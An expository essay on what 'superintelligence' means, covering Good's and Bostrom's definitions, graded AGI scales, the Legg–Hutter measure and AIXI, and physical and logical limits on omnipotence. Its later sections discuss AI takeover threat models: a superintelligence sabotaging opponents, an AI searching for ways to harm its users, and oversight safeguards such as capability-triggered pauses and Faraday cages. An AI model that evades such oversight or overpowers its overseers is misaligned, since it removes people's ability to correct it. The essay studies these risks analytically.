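# What counts as superintelligence: an omnipotent ideal or the projected endpoint of current AI research

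## What the word has meant and what a definition must settle

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive domains. Current discussion is mostly about artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would come from further progress in AI. Writers usually distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a human on most cognitive tasks. People who accept these definitions still disagree about which humans a superintelligence must surpass and by how much.

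That disagreement carries over into arguments about risk. Suppose two people differ on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. One pictures a mind without limits, able to get around any safeguard and achieve any goal, and he concludes that nobody could survive a conflict with it. The other pictures a much better version of the systems of 2026, faster and more reliable but still dependent on data centres, money and people who carry out its requests, and she concludes that a careful society could contain it. Each might well accept the other's conclusion if they were picturing the same system. Evidence about current AI will not resolve their disagreement until they notice that they mean different things by "superintelligence".

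### From Good to Bostrom

The idea is older than the current use of the word. The British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wanted this to happen, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

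Good's definition is demanding because it covers "all" intellectual activities, so a single one at which people stayed ahead would disqualify the machine. But the standard is modest in that the machine only has to beat "any man", one at a time, and it could do that and still lose to a laboratory or a government. His argument for the explosion also relies on much less than his definition requires, because a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines would be enough to start the process.

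The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word "superintelligence" its usual meaning. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains". It would be ahead in "practically every" field, from social skills to creative work in science. "Practically every" is looser than Good's "all". Bostrom left open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. In a 2009 answer for the online magazine Edge, he wrote of a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain".

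Bostrom's best-known wording, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, covers an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". This version omits the earlier comparison with the best human brains, so taken literally it doesn't specify whether "humans" means typical people, champions or everyone together. It also doesn't specify which domains are of interest.

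### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In the same book, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary from an online reading group. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A researcher whose mind ran at a thousand times human speed would do about four years' work in one working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on jobs that can be split into parts, as when a huge workforce of AI programmers checks every file of an operating system at the same time. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot in practice do at all. Bostrom compared this difference to the gap between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee could not follow a proof in algebra even with unlimited time.

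These forms are good at different things. According to the reading group's summary, someone who searches the internet for a fact at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner. Bostrom thought the differences would matter less in the long run, because each form could eventually produce the others.

In a lecture at Gresham College, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) doubted that speed belongs on the list. He found it hard to relate speed itself to any advance in a program's intelligence, since enough parallel hardware can always provide more of it. A very large memory with efficient retrieval seemed to him a better candidate. Wilks has a point about the ordinary meaning of "intelligent", since thinking faster does not make a shallow thinker deep. But the distinction may matter little to anyone competing with a mind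 that does four years of work each day.

### The choices every definition makes

Anyone who defines superintelligence, including a legislator who wants to restrict it, has to decide who the system must outperform, at what, and by how much. They also have to decide whether many copies of a system count as one, and whether the word describes what a system can do on cognitive tasks or what it can change in the world. People often make these last two decisions without noticing.

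A definition must settle whom the system is compared with, which could be a typical person, the best expert, a large organisation or all of humanity. The choice can reverse the conclusion about a system. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with people fluent in English. A translation program slightly better than the median professional translator would earn a middling grade on that basis, but it would rank near the top of a random sample of adults, because most of them cannot translate between the two languages at all.

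A usable definition also has to fix which tools people may use in the comparison, for instance by limiting them to those available in a given year. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe in *From AGI to ASI* that people can do more with better technology, so the human standard keeps changing. If people may use anything they can invent, they could in theory build a superintelligence and hand it the task, and no system would ever count as superior to them.

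A definition of superintelligence must settle how wide a range of tasks a system has to do well. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any mathematician. Stockfish, a chess program, beats every human player. AlphaFold, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than the world's leading scientists. Nobody calls the calculator superintelligent, and hardly anyone would use the word for the other two, because each does only one kind of thing. If the definition did not require breadth, superintelligence would have existed for decades without threatening anyone.

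It is harder to say how much breadth is enough. Morris and colleagues, who work at DeepMind, divide systems into "narrow" and "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to this division because it makes generality a yes-or-no matter. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they instead propose graded levels based on the number and diversity of tasks a system has mastered. Under either approach, someone has to choose the tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this is usually the party making the claim, and that a result is only as general as the set of tasks behind it. A company could therefore strengthen its claim to have built a superintelligence by choosing the tasks itself.

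To describe the margin by which a superintelligence must surpass humans, Good wrote "far" and Bostrom "much" and later "greatly", but neither gave a number. In chess the margin can be measured, because a lead of 400 points under the Elo rating system predicts that the stronger player will score about ten points out of eleven. General wisdom has no comparable unit. Some definitions drop the margin altogether. Morris and colleagues require only that the system outperform all humans, by however little. Genewein and colleagues go lower still in a side remark, where they allow that a system at only expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. No human is an expert in medicine, contract law, materials science and forty languages, so great breadth can make up for the lack of a margin in any one field.

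**Copies.** A company that has trained one AI model can run many copies of it, each starting with everything the original has learned. Suppose a single copy works about as well as a competent engineer, and the company runs a million of them. Whether the company has a superintelligence depends on what counts as one system. Bostrom's 1998 paper excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain, such as holding a real-time conversation. But the same paper allows a superintelligence to be an ensemble of networked computers, and his 2014 book explicitly includes collectives. A million copies that share memories and give a single joint answer fall somewhere between a company and an intellect. Genewein and colleagues accept that one ASI may consist of millions of instances, and they avoid having to decide what counts as one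 system by using large groups of human experts as the threshold.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale with a single model. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because people will use it in that form. They compare the drawback of this approach to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed her a calculator.

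A definition must settle whether superintelligence refers to capability, which is what a system can do on cognitive tasks, or power, which is what it can change in the world with the resources and access it has. The two often go together, but a system can have one without much of the other. A system that could solve any open problem in biology, but ran on an isolated computer and answered written questions from three people, would have great capability and little power of its own. A simple program that controls a large dam has great power but little capability.

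Good and Bostrom both defined their terms by capability, and Bostrom used a separate phrase, "decisive strategic advantage", for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Morris and colleagues also define theirs by capability. They argue that a definition should rest on what a system has the potential to do, because measures such as the share of jobs it has taken over also depend on law, ethics and public acceptance. They add a separate scale for autonomy, from no AI to a fully autonomous agent. Higher capability makes more autonomy possible, but designers and users still choose how much to grant.

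The distinction affects both people's arguments in the opening example. To conclude that a system "far better than us at every cognitive task" is "able to do whatever it wants", he needs a further premise about how capability turns into results. Her objection that the system has no hands doesn't refute a claim about capability.

### A graded scale

Morris and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to turn these choices into a scale. They rate performance at six levels and record separately whether a system is narrow or general. The percentiles compare systems with skilled adults, and a general system must reach a level's threshold on most cognitive tasks. The examples are their ratings from September 2023.

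| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile | Siri, Alexa | not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
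| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | ASI, not yet achieved |

A later version of the paper renames level 4, which had been called "Virtuoso". The chatbot ratings are now three years old, and Genewein and colleagues write that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough for AGI.

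On this scale ASI is the bottom right-hand cell, a system that does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Morris and colleagues add that it might have abilities people lack, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals, which brings their top level close to Bostrom's quality superintelligence. They say that they place individual systems only approximately. They put Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at level 4, while *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites it as an early case of superhuman performance.

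The bigger gap is in the word "most", because Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks that make a system general or fix the share of them it must pass. They expect a very high share, probably short of 100%, since individual people are uneven too and still count as generally intelligent. AI systems are uneven in a stranger way, which a single level summarises badly. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that reach expert level on many hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple.

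In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, a DeepMind team that includes three people who co-wrote the original scale, responded with a method that assigns no overall level. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition. Researchers would give the same unpublished tasks to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then profile the system by reporting the percentage of people it beats in each faculty.

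Their paper concerns AGI, but one of its technical points also applies to the superhuman level. They consider requiring a system to match the best score in the human sample on every faculty, and note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. A sample of ordinary adults is also unlikely to include the best mathematician or negotiator alive. The criterion "outperforms 100% of humans" is therefore hard to verify outside fields like chess, where the best humans are known and willing to play.

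### Four positions

People have combined these choices in four main ways. Some theorists mean the theoretical maximum, the highest score any agent could reach on a formal measure of intelligence, which the idealised agent AIXI attains by definition. Others reserve the word for overwhelming superintelligence, a system with physical limits but so far ahead of humanity as a whole that humanity could not successfully oppose it. A third group uses an endpoint definition and means whatever current AI systems will become if present research and trends continue. Critics deny that the word names one thing, often because they think human intelligence is itself a collection of specialised capabilities, as *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues.

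## Superintelligence as the theoretical maximum

To avoid the shifting human standard, some theorists work out the best that any agent could do and call that maximum, or anything close to it, "superintelligence."

This approach makes most sense for machines that are very unlike people. An IQ score only ranks a person relative to a group. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) objected to scoring machines this way because some might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the comparison group would change with every advance in technology. They wanted an absolute scale that could measure a fly, a person, a chess computer and systems not yet designed. Their scale covers every task that a computer could pose, so nobody has to choose the tasks.

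A scale of this kind can also have a maximum, which helps with forecasting because it applies to any design. Genewein and colleagues point out that people who extrapolate from present systems may picture something very different from the superintelligence that eventually arrives.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned each part of that phrase into mathematics.

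An agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and a correct guess wins a dollar. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins turn out to be heavily biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. Almost any game, test or problem fits this format. The agent's score is

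Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π (pi) stands for the agent's policy, the rule that picks its next action given everything that has happened so far. μ (mu) stands for an environment, and Σ means adding up the results over every environment a computer could simulate, including those with random events. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.

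K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A typical random string of the same length has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives the environment a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity.

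Some weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter based theirs on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but 58 is the wrong answer on an intelligence test. An agent that prefers simple explanations does well on the Legg–Hutter measure because simple environments carry more weight.

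Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Third | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Weighted score** | | | **0.253** | **0.278** |

B is more intelligent on this measure, although A beats it in the simplest environment, which counts the most. Most of B's advantage comes from the second environment. B's excellent result in the third adds only 0.028 to its score.

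Breadth also raises an agent's score on the real measure. Chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, so Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score below a very basic program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one.

### How AIXI works

Hutter introduced AIXI, the agent that scores highest on this measure, in 2000. He and Legg later derived the measure from a ranking of agents that he had constructed to match AIXI's equations. Leike (2016), whose thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* Hutter supervised, therefore finds AIXI's maximal score unsurprising. The score follows from how Legg and Hutter set up the measure and is not a discovery about intelligence.

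AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in. Before observing anything, it gives each hypothesis a weight that halves with each additional bit of complexity. This is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s for predicting sequences. After each observation, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted the observation.

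AIXI averages the expected reward of each possible plan over all environments, using their current weights, and takes the first step of the best plan. It then observes the result, updates the weights and plans again. The theory does not settle how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones, so whoever specifies AIXI must decide.

In a version small enough to work out on paper, an agent faces one of three machines, each with a left and a right button. It gets two presses, and each rewarded press is worth 0.5. The first machine has a complexity of 2 bits and always rewards the left button. The second has a complexity of 3 bits and always rewards the right button. The third has a complexity of 5 bits and rewards the right button on the first press and the left button on the second.

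The weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32 correspond to probabilities of 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. The agent presses left, because that brings a reward with a probability of 8/13. If the reward comes, only the first machine remains possible and the agent presses left again. If it doesn't, the first machine is no longer possible, the probability of the second rises to 4/5, and the agent presses right.

This agent earns 1 on the first machine, 0.5 on the second and nothing on the third. A fixed routine of right and then left would earn 1 on the third machine, but only 0.5 on each of the others. The planning agent's weighted score is about 0.31 and the routine's is about 0.22. No strategy can get a higher weighted score than the planning agent, even though the planning agent fails on the third machine.

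### What the optimality result covers

The theorem about AIXI is the same kind of claim on an infinite scale. No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when rewards are averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Genewein and colleagues stress that this does not mean AIXI earns the highest reward in every individual environment.

Legg and Hutter use a game to show that an intelligent agent can still be unlucky. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each one and asks "Yes or No?". A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player has worked this out and says yes, but this time the questioner shoots him. A less intelligent player might have missed the pattern, said no and survived. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows, so even an agent with a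 perfect score would not be omnipotent, because those actions can still fail.

AIXI may never learn to act optimally, because it may not explore enough on its own. In 2007 Legg and Hutter wrote that it eventually does learn to act optimally wherever a general agent can. Leike reports that the theorem they cited has caused great confusion, because its original statement did not make clear whose experience the agent learns from. AIXI would learn enough from the experience of an agent that explores thoroughly.

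Laurent Orseau proved that in some computable environments AIXI never becomes optimal, because of what he called the "good enough effect". At some point AIXI stops experimenting because it expects less reward from another experiment than from what it is already doing. If an option it has abandoned later becomes the best one, AIXI doesn't find out. In Leike's example, it then permanently falls short of the best possible result by half the maximum reward.

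Leike also proved that Thompson sampling does become optimal on average. An agent using this method picks one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts as if it were true, and then picks again. These random choices keep it exploring. It can't have a higher Legg–Hutter score than AIXI under the same prior, but AIXI isn't guaranteed to become optimal in this way. So even within this theory, "the best possible agent" can mean the one with the highest score or one that is guaranteed to become optimal over time.

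### Objections to the ideal

No computer can run AIXI, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program that describes an environment, and even with that program, planning would take far too long. If "superintelligence" meant this theoretical maximum, no machine could qualify.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not also be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they defined it as a sequence that passes a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passes them all. Legg and Hutter prefer to define the ideal cleanly and then look for good approximations. For example, a tester could generate random programs as environments, run an agent in each and weight the results. Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical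 test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building one is not straightforward.

Leike proved that computable agents can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Such an agent only needs a table of what AIXI would do for enough steps, because later rewards count for very little in his version of the measure. The proof shows that a suitable table exists but gives no practical way to fill one in.

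Legg and Hutter would count such an agent as highly intelligent, since they deliberately leave efficiency out of their definition. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. That seems right about what the word "intelligence" means. But real systems have limited computing power, and much of what makes one better than another is how well it uses that power. The measure doesn't reflect this unless it affects the rewards.

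AIXI models the world as separate from itself, connected only by the actions it sends and the observations it receives. It considers only computable environments, and AIXI itself is not computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI or a second agent like it. Any real AI system is embedded in the world it acts on, because its hardware is part of that world, and it may share that world with other systems as capable as itself.

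Leike made progress on the case of several agents by constructing a large class of environments in which each agent's hypotheses include the others' policies. He showed that agents using Thompson sampling over this class learn to respond almost optimally to one another. According to Genewein and colleagues, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses both problems with a version of the theory in which an agent can reason about worlds that contain other universal agents. The objection therefore applies more to AIXI as Hutter first defined it than to the whole approach.

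**The reference machine.** The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, in the theory's terms, on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Theorists often treat this dependence as minor because any such computer can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length. Changing the machine therefore changes the length of any shortest program by at most a constant number of bits, and in pure prediction it adds only a limited number of errors.

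However, a difference of a few bits can change how agents rank. Suppose that on a different reference machine the second environment in the table above takes 5 bits instead of 3, while the other two stay the same. Agent A now scores 0.234 and agent B 0.203, which reverses their order even though neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed a prior under which any departure from a chosen routine very probably leads to zero reward forever. An AIXI agent with this prior keeps to the routine as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from it. Because it never departs from the routine, it never gathers the evidence that would correct the prior.

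An AIXI built on one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when its intelligence is measured with another. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine suits it. Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter himself invented AIXI and helped define the measure.

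Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine can change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as people used only simple machines. This partly answers the objection, since the worst examples do depend on contrived machines. However, nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter still think AIXI may serve as a gold standard for AI, relative to a chosen machine. Choosing the machine takes human judgement, which the measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

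People care how a system performs in this world, and its average performance over all computable worlds may be a poor guide to that. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well a human would score on their measure of universal intelligence, because much of the brain specialises in information from the human senses. They wondered whether some machine learning algorithms might already score higher than a person. If so, a system could surpass humans on this measure and still be unable to run a business or win an argument.

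The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to giving simpler environments more weight, because they know of no serious reason to believe that such environments are more likely to be real. They also doubt that there is a single best way to decide under uncertainty. Decision theorists agree that one should discard any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. But this usually leaves several options, each best in some circumstances, and Dominitz and Manski think one can at most make a reasonable choice among them.

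The main example is missing data. In the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey, more than 40% of responses about income are missing. Surveying more people in the same way would not reveal what the households that didn't answer earn. AIXI would still estimate those incomes, but it would have to rely on its prior where the data are missing.

A theorem from Leike and Hutter strengthens this objection. They proved that without weights, no agent is strictly worse than another across all computable environments, because for any agent one can construct an environment that rewards its choices and punishes a rival's. The step on which decision theorists agree therefore rules out no agent, and AIXI's superiority depends entirely on the weights. Defenders of the measure can answer that every claim to general intelligence relies on some such weighting, even if only tacitly. That is a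 fair defense of using weights in general, but it gives no reason to prefer the measure's particular weights.

Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the measure to tasks of current or future human interest. A strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so they also mention a softer version that gives such tasks more weight. Both versions again require someone to decide which tasks matter.

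### AIXI as an upper bound on ASI

Legg and Hutter co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* with twelve others, and their theory has a limited but definite role in the report. Genewein and colleagues call the theoretical maximum "universal AI" and place ASI below it on a continuum. Engineers could approach this maximum but never reach it. The writers say they do not use the Legg–Hutter score literally, but it gives them a reason to treat intelligence as a matter of degree, so they can discuss the route from AGI to ASI without an exact threshold for either.

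The bound applies to learning, so the fair comparison is between AIXI and a method of training AI systems. A finished model has already learned from a huge amount of data, and AIXI would need the same data first. Even then, a specialised system could beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but AIXI must eventually outperform it as the set grows broader. The theory also limits how much any system can learn from a given amount of data, since no predictor makes fewer errors than Solomonoff's on average over all computable environments.

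Nobody knows how far humans fall below the upper bound set by AIXI, which makes the bound less useful. Human scores are unknown and would vary with the reference machine. Physical limits must also keep real computers somewhere below AIXI. The theory is therefore compatible both with machines far surpassing people and with machines stalling soon after reaching human level.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the theory and current practice. They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which explains what engines can achieve but not how to build a modern one. Some programs that approximate AIXI provably improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to keep improving steadily. The theory has not been the main driver of recent progress in AI.

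Current large language models may be connected to AIXI. Developers train them to predict text, and a model that predicts well has in effect found a way to compress its data. One can view this training as a crude approximation of AIXI's universal predictor, limited by the available computing power. AIXI also plans, and developers now add some planning by letting models search and reason before they act. Whether these additions come close to what the theory prescribes is an open question.

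On this basis, Genewein and colleagues suggest that current methods might reach ASI without a fundamental theoretical barrier. They call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and note that today's models still have trouble with continual learning, very long inputs and robust planning. They also think engineers may build ASI before anyone has reconciled theory with practice.

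## Why omnipotence is rarely defended, and where it is still assumed

Hardly anyone defends the omnipotent conception of superintelligence when asked about it directly. It holds that a superintelligence could bring about any outcome it wanted, which goes much further than having the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence. AIXI has such a score and can still fail. But people also call a system "all-powerful" when they mean something weaker. They may mean that it could bring about anything anyone can describe, do anything the laws of physics allow, or only do whatever it took to defeat humanity.

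The chess engine Stockfish beats every human player without being omnipotent at chess. It cannot checkmate on its first move, because the rules make that impossible. The rules do allow a win in four moves, but only if the opponent blunders, which Stockfish can't force. Similarly, a superintelligence might be unable to do many things we can describe, including many that are physically possible, and still win a conflict with people. Showing that it isn't omnipotent therefore doesn't settle whether it would win.

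### Six kinds of limit

Genewein and colleagues write that ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. They sort its limits into six kinds, listed here with an example of each.

| Limit | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | How fast signals travel, and how much energy, time and space computation needs | No reply from Mars can arrive within five minutes of the question |
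| Real time | How soon results come from experiments that nobody can simulate precisely enough | An effect on health that takes twenty years to appear takes twenty years to observe |
| Physical manipulation | Which arrangements of matter anyone can build, how fast and at what cost | A power station needs materials, energy and time to build |
| Ignorance | What anyone can predict or control with incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements | No skill helps in picking the numbers in a fair lottery |
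| Computational complexity | Which problems a computer can solve in a practical amount of time | No known method quickly finds the shortest route through every possible set of cities |
| Logic | Which questions any procedure can answer | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop |

One impossible task is enough to refute the claim that a superintelligence could do anything describable. An example from logic is writing a program that can always determine whether a given program will stop. The proof that this is impossible is short and goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. Suppose such a program existed. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the first one on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts, so that it runs forever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stops if the prediction is that it will run forever. The prediction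 is wrong either way, so the first program cannot exist, however intelligent its designer is.

Energy requirements also limit computation. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat, which is proportional to the temperature and comes to about 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules at room temperature. This is tiny, but it matters for problems that grow very fast. For example, a file encrypted with a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible keys. A computer that tried them all at room temperature, and erased only one bit per guess, would need about 3 × 10^56 joules, while the Sun will release roughly 10^44 joules in its lifetime. Cooling the computer would reduce the energy needed by a few orders of magnitude at most. A reversible computer, which erases almost nothing, could in principle avoid most of this energy use, but nobody has built one on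 a useful scale.

Trying every key is hopeless, but a system could still read the file by finding a mistake in the encryption software or tricking someone who knew the password. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about complexity theory, whose limits often concern the worst case. A delivery company can't count on finding the shortest route for its vans, but a route that is one per cent longer will do.

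The claim that a superintelligence could do anything physically possible fails too, mostly because the system may lack the information a task requires. Writing down next week's winning lottery numbers is physically possible, but if the draw is fair and nobody can rig it, a superintelligence that buys one ticket has the same chance of winning as anyone else with one ticket. Someone could rescue the claim by adding that the system has all the information, time, energy and materials it needs. But we would then learn very little about a real system, which starts with particular resources and has to obtain the rest.

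### What the limits leave open

Genewein and colleagues warn that their six limits don't make it easy to predict whether ASI could "cure" ageing, simulate complete human brains, or restore the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times, so it would be a mistake to rule out such feats. They also write that even if AI progress continues far beyond human level, it doesn't follow that ASI would certainly achieve them.

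Predicting whether an AI system could slow human ageing requires studying ageing itself, because the general limits set by physics and logic are little help. No law of physics or logic requires human cells to deteriorate at their present rate, but none guarantees that a treatment exists or that a system could find one soon. If a drug slowed ageing slightly, people might have to take it for years before anyone could measure the effect. A good enough simulation of the human body would shorten the wait, but whether one is feasible depends on details of biology that nobody yet knows.

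The physical limits are also far beyond current hardware. Bremermann's limit, a bound on the speed of computation, is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of matter. A leading AI chip performs roughly 10^15 or 10^16 operations per second. The units don't match exactly, but the gap is more than thirty orders of magnitude, so physics allows computers vastly more powerful than any in 2026. Anyone who expects AI to stall near human level needs a reason other than physical limits, such as cost or a shortage of data.

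### What writers on AI risk claim

Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is one of the best-known people who expect superintelligence to end in disaster, does not defend the omnipotent conception. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky (2016) writes that a superintelligence is "not omnipotent and can't obtain every describable outcome". He also presumes that it would not be infinitely smart, infinitely fast or all-knowing if the laws of physics are anything like what physicists now believe.

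He adds that "bounded" does not imply "small". A supernova's heat is finite, but an ordinary flame-retardant suit would not protect anyone from it. His standard for a superintelligence is comparative. Among other things, no human should be able to think of a plan that would serve its goals better than the one it chooses.

Yudkowsky also explains how a system with limits might get around them. A competent player can always force a draw in noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence can't beat that player by making better moves on the board. But if it badly wanted to win a real game, it might sabotage the other player. The real world allows many more moves than the rules of the game do, which is a good reason to distrust a safety argument that considers only the expected moves, but it doesn't show that a winning move always exists.

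Nick Bostrom (2006) uses stronger wording in the abstract of *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, where he writes that a superintelligence "may become unstoppably powerful" because of its greater intellect and what it might invent. An unstoppable system would need enough power to defeat any opposition, but not the power to do everything, and Bostrom writes only that a superintelligence "may" become unstoppable.

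In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's 2014 book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) attributed to Bostrom the view that an "almost omnipotent superintelligence" would follow fairly soon after human-level AI. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* objects that Bostrom never claims that intelligence can be infinite or can produce "omnipotence". MIRI shares many of Bostrom's concerns and is not neutral, but the correction fits his wording in 2006.

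The difference between an omnipotent superintelligence and a merely unstoppable one affects what evidence is needed, though it might not matter to anyone the system had defeated. To show that a system would be unstoppable, one has to compare it with the people, institutions and machines that would try to stop it. Davis also objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power, which applies even to the weaker claim that a system would be unstoppable. *Superintelligence 8*, a later summary from the online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes this objection.

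### Omnipotence as a stress test

Yudkowsky does use omnipotence deliberately in one place. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), he asks designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could choose any outcome directly. If the AI would then do something terrible, he wants them to treat that as a bug, even if they are confident that it will never have such power.

Yudkowsky's analogy is a rocket whose software would crash and make the engines explode if four planets lined up. NASA engineers who discovered this would fix the code even if no such alignment was due for a century, because the crash would show that the software mishandles some more general case, which might arise sooner and in a less exotic form. He likewise considers it a design flaw for a program to search for ways to harm its users, even if everyone expects the search to find nothing.

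The test changes how one would design a safeguard. Suppose programmers plan to watch an AI for unexpected gains in capability and pause it if they see one. This works only if the gain is slow enough for them to react. A design that passed the test would detect the new capability automatically and pause until the programmers approved its use. An AI that only avoids a list of forbidden actions could also do something harmful that nobody had thought to forbid. If it were instead limited to the kinds of action its users had approved, it would still be barred from unfamiliar ones when its options suddenly increased.

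Yudkowsky assumes unlimited power when judging an AI's design, but he doesn't predict that the AI will have it. In case the design fails, he also recommends backup precautions based on realistic estimates of what the AI could do, such as keeping its hardware in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. A cage would be pointless against an omnipotent system.

It is less clear that the assumption sets the right standard. Engineers normally add a safety margin to the greatest load they expect, and nobody calls a bridge defective because it would collapse under an infinite weight. But bridge builders know roughly what their bridges will carry, and Yudkowsky points out that it is hard to be very confident about the upper limit of an advanced AI's power. That seems to justify a very large margin, though it may not justify an infinite one. Most people would probably fail the test,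 and societies still trust them with limited power.

Failing the test is also weak evidence of how likely a design is to cause harm. A design that would cause a disaster if it were omnipotent might cause none with the power it will actually have. So anyone who cites a failed test as evidence of a coming catastrophe still has to show that a real system would be powerful enough for the flaw to cause one.

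### Whether people could still intervene

Some arguments seem to rely implicitly on near-omnipotence, and their wording can make this hard to notice. *AI Safety*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, summarises a common worry that AI with superhuman capacities "could use those capacities to achieve any kind of goal". This could mean that the system might have any sort of goal, including a terrible one. It could also mean that the system would achieve whatever goal it had, which would make it close to omnipotent. The worry requires only that the system might have a harmful goal and enough ability to achieve that goal.

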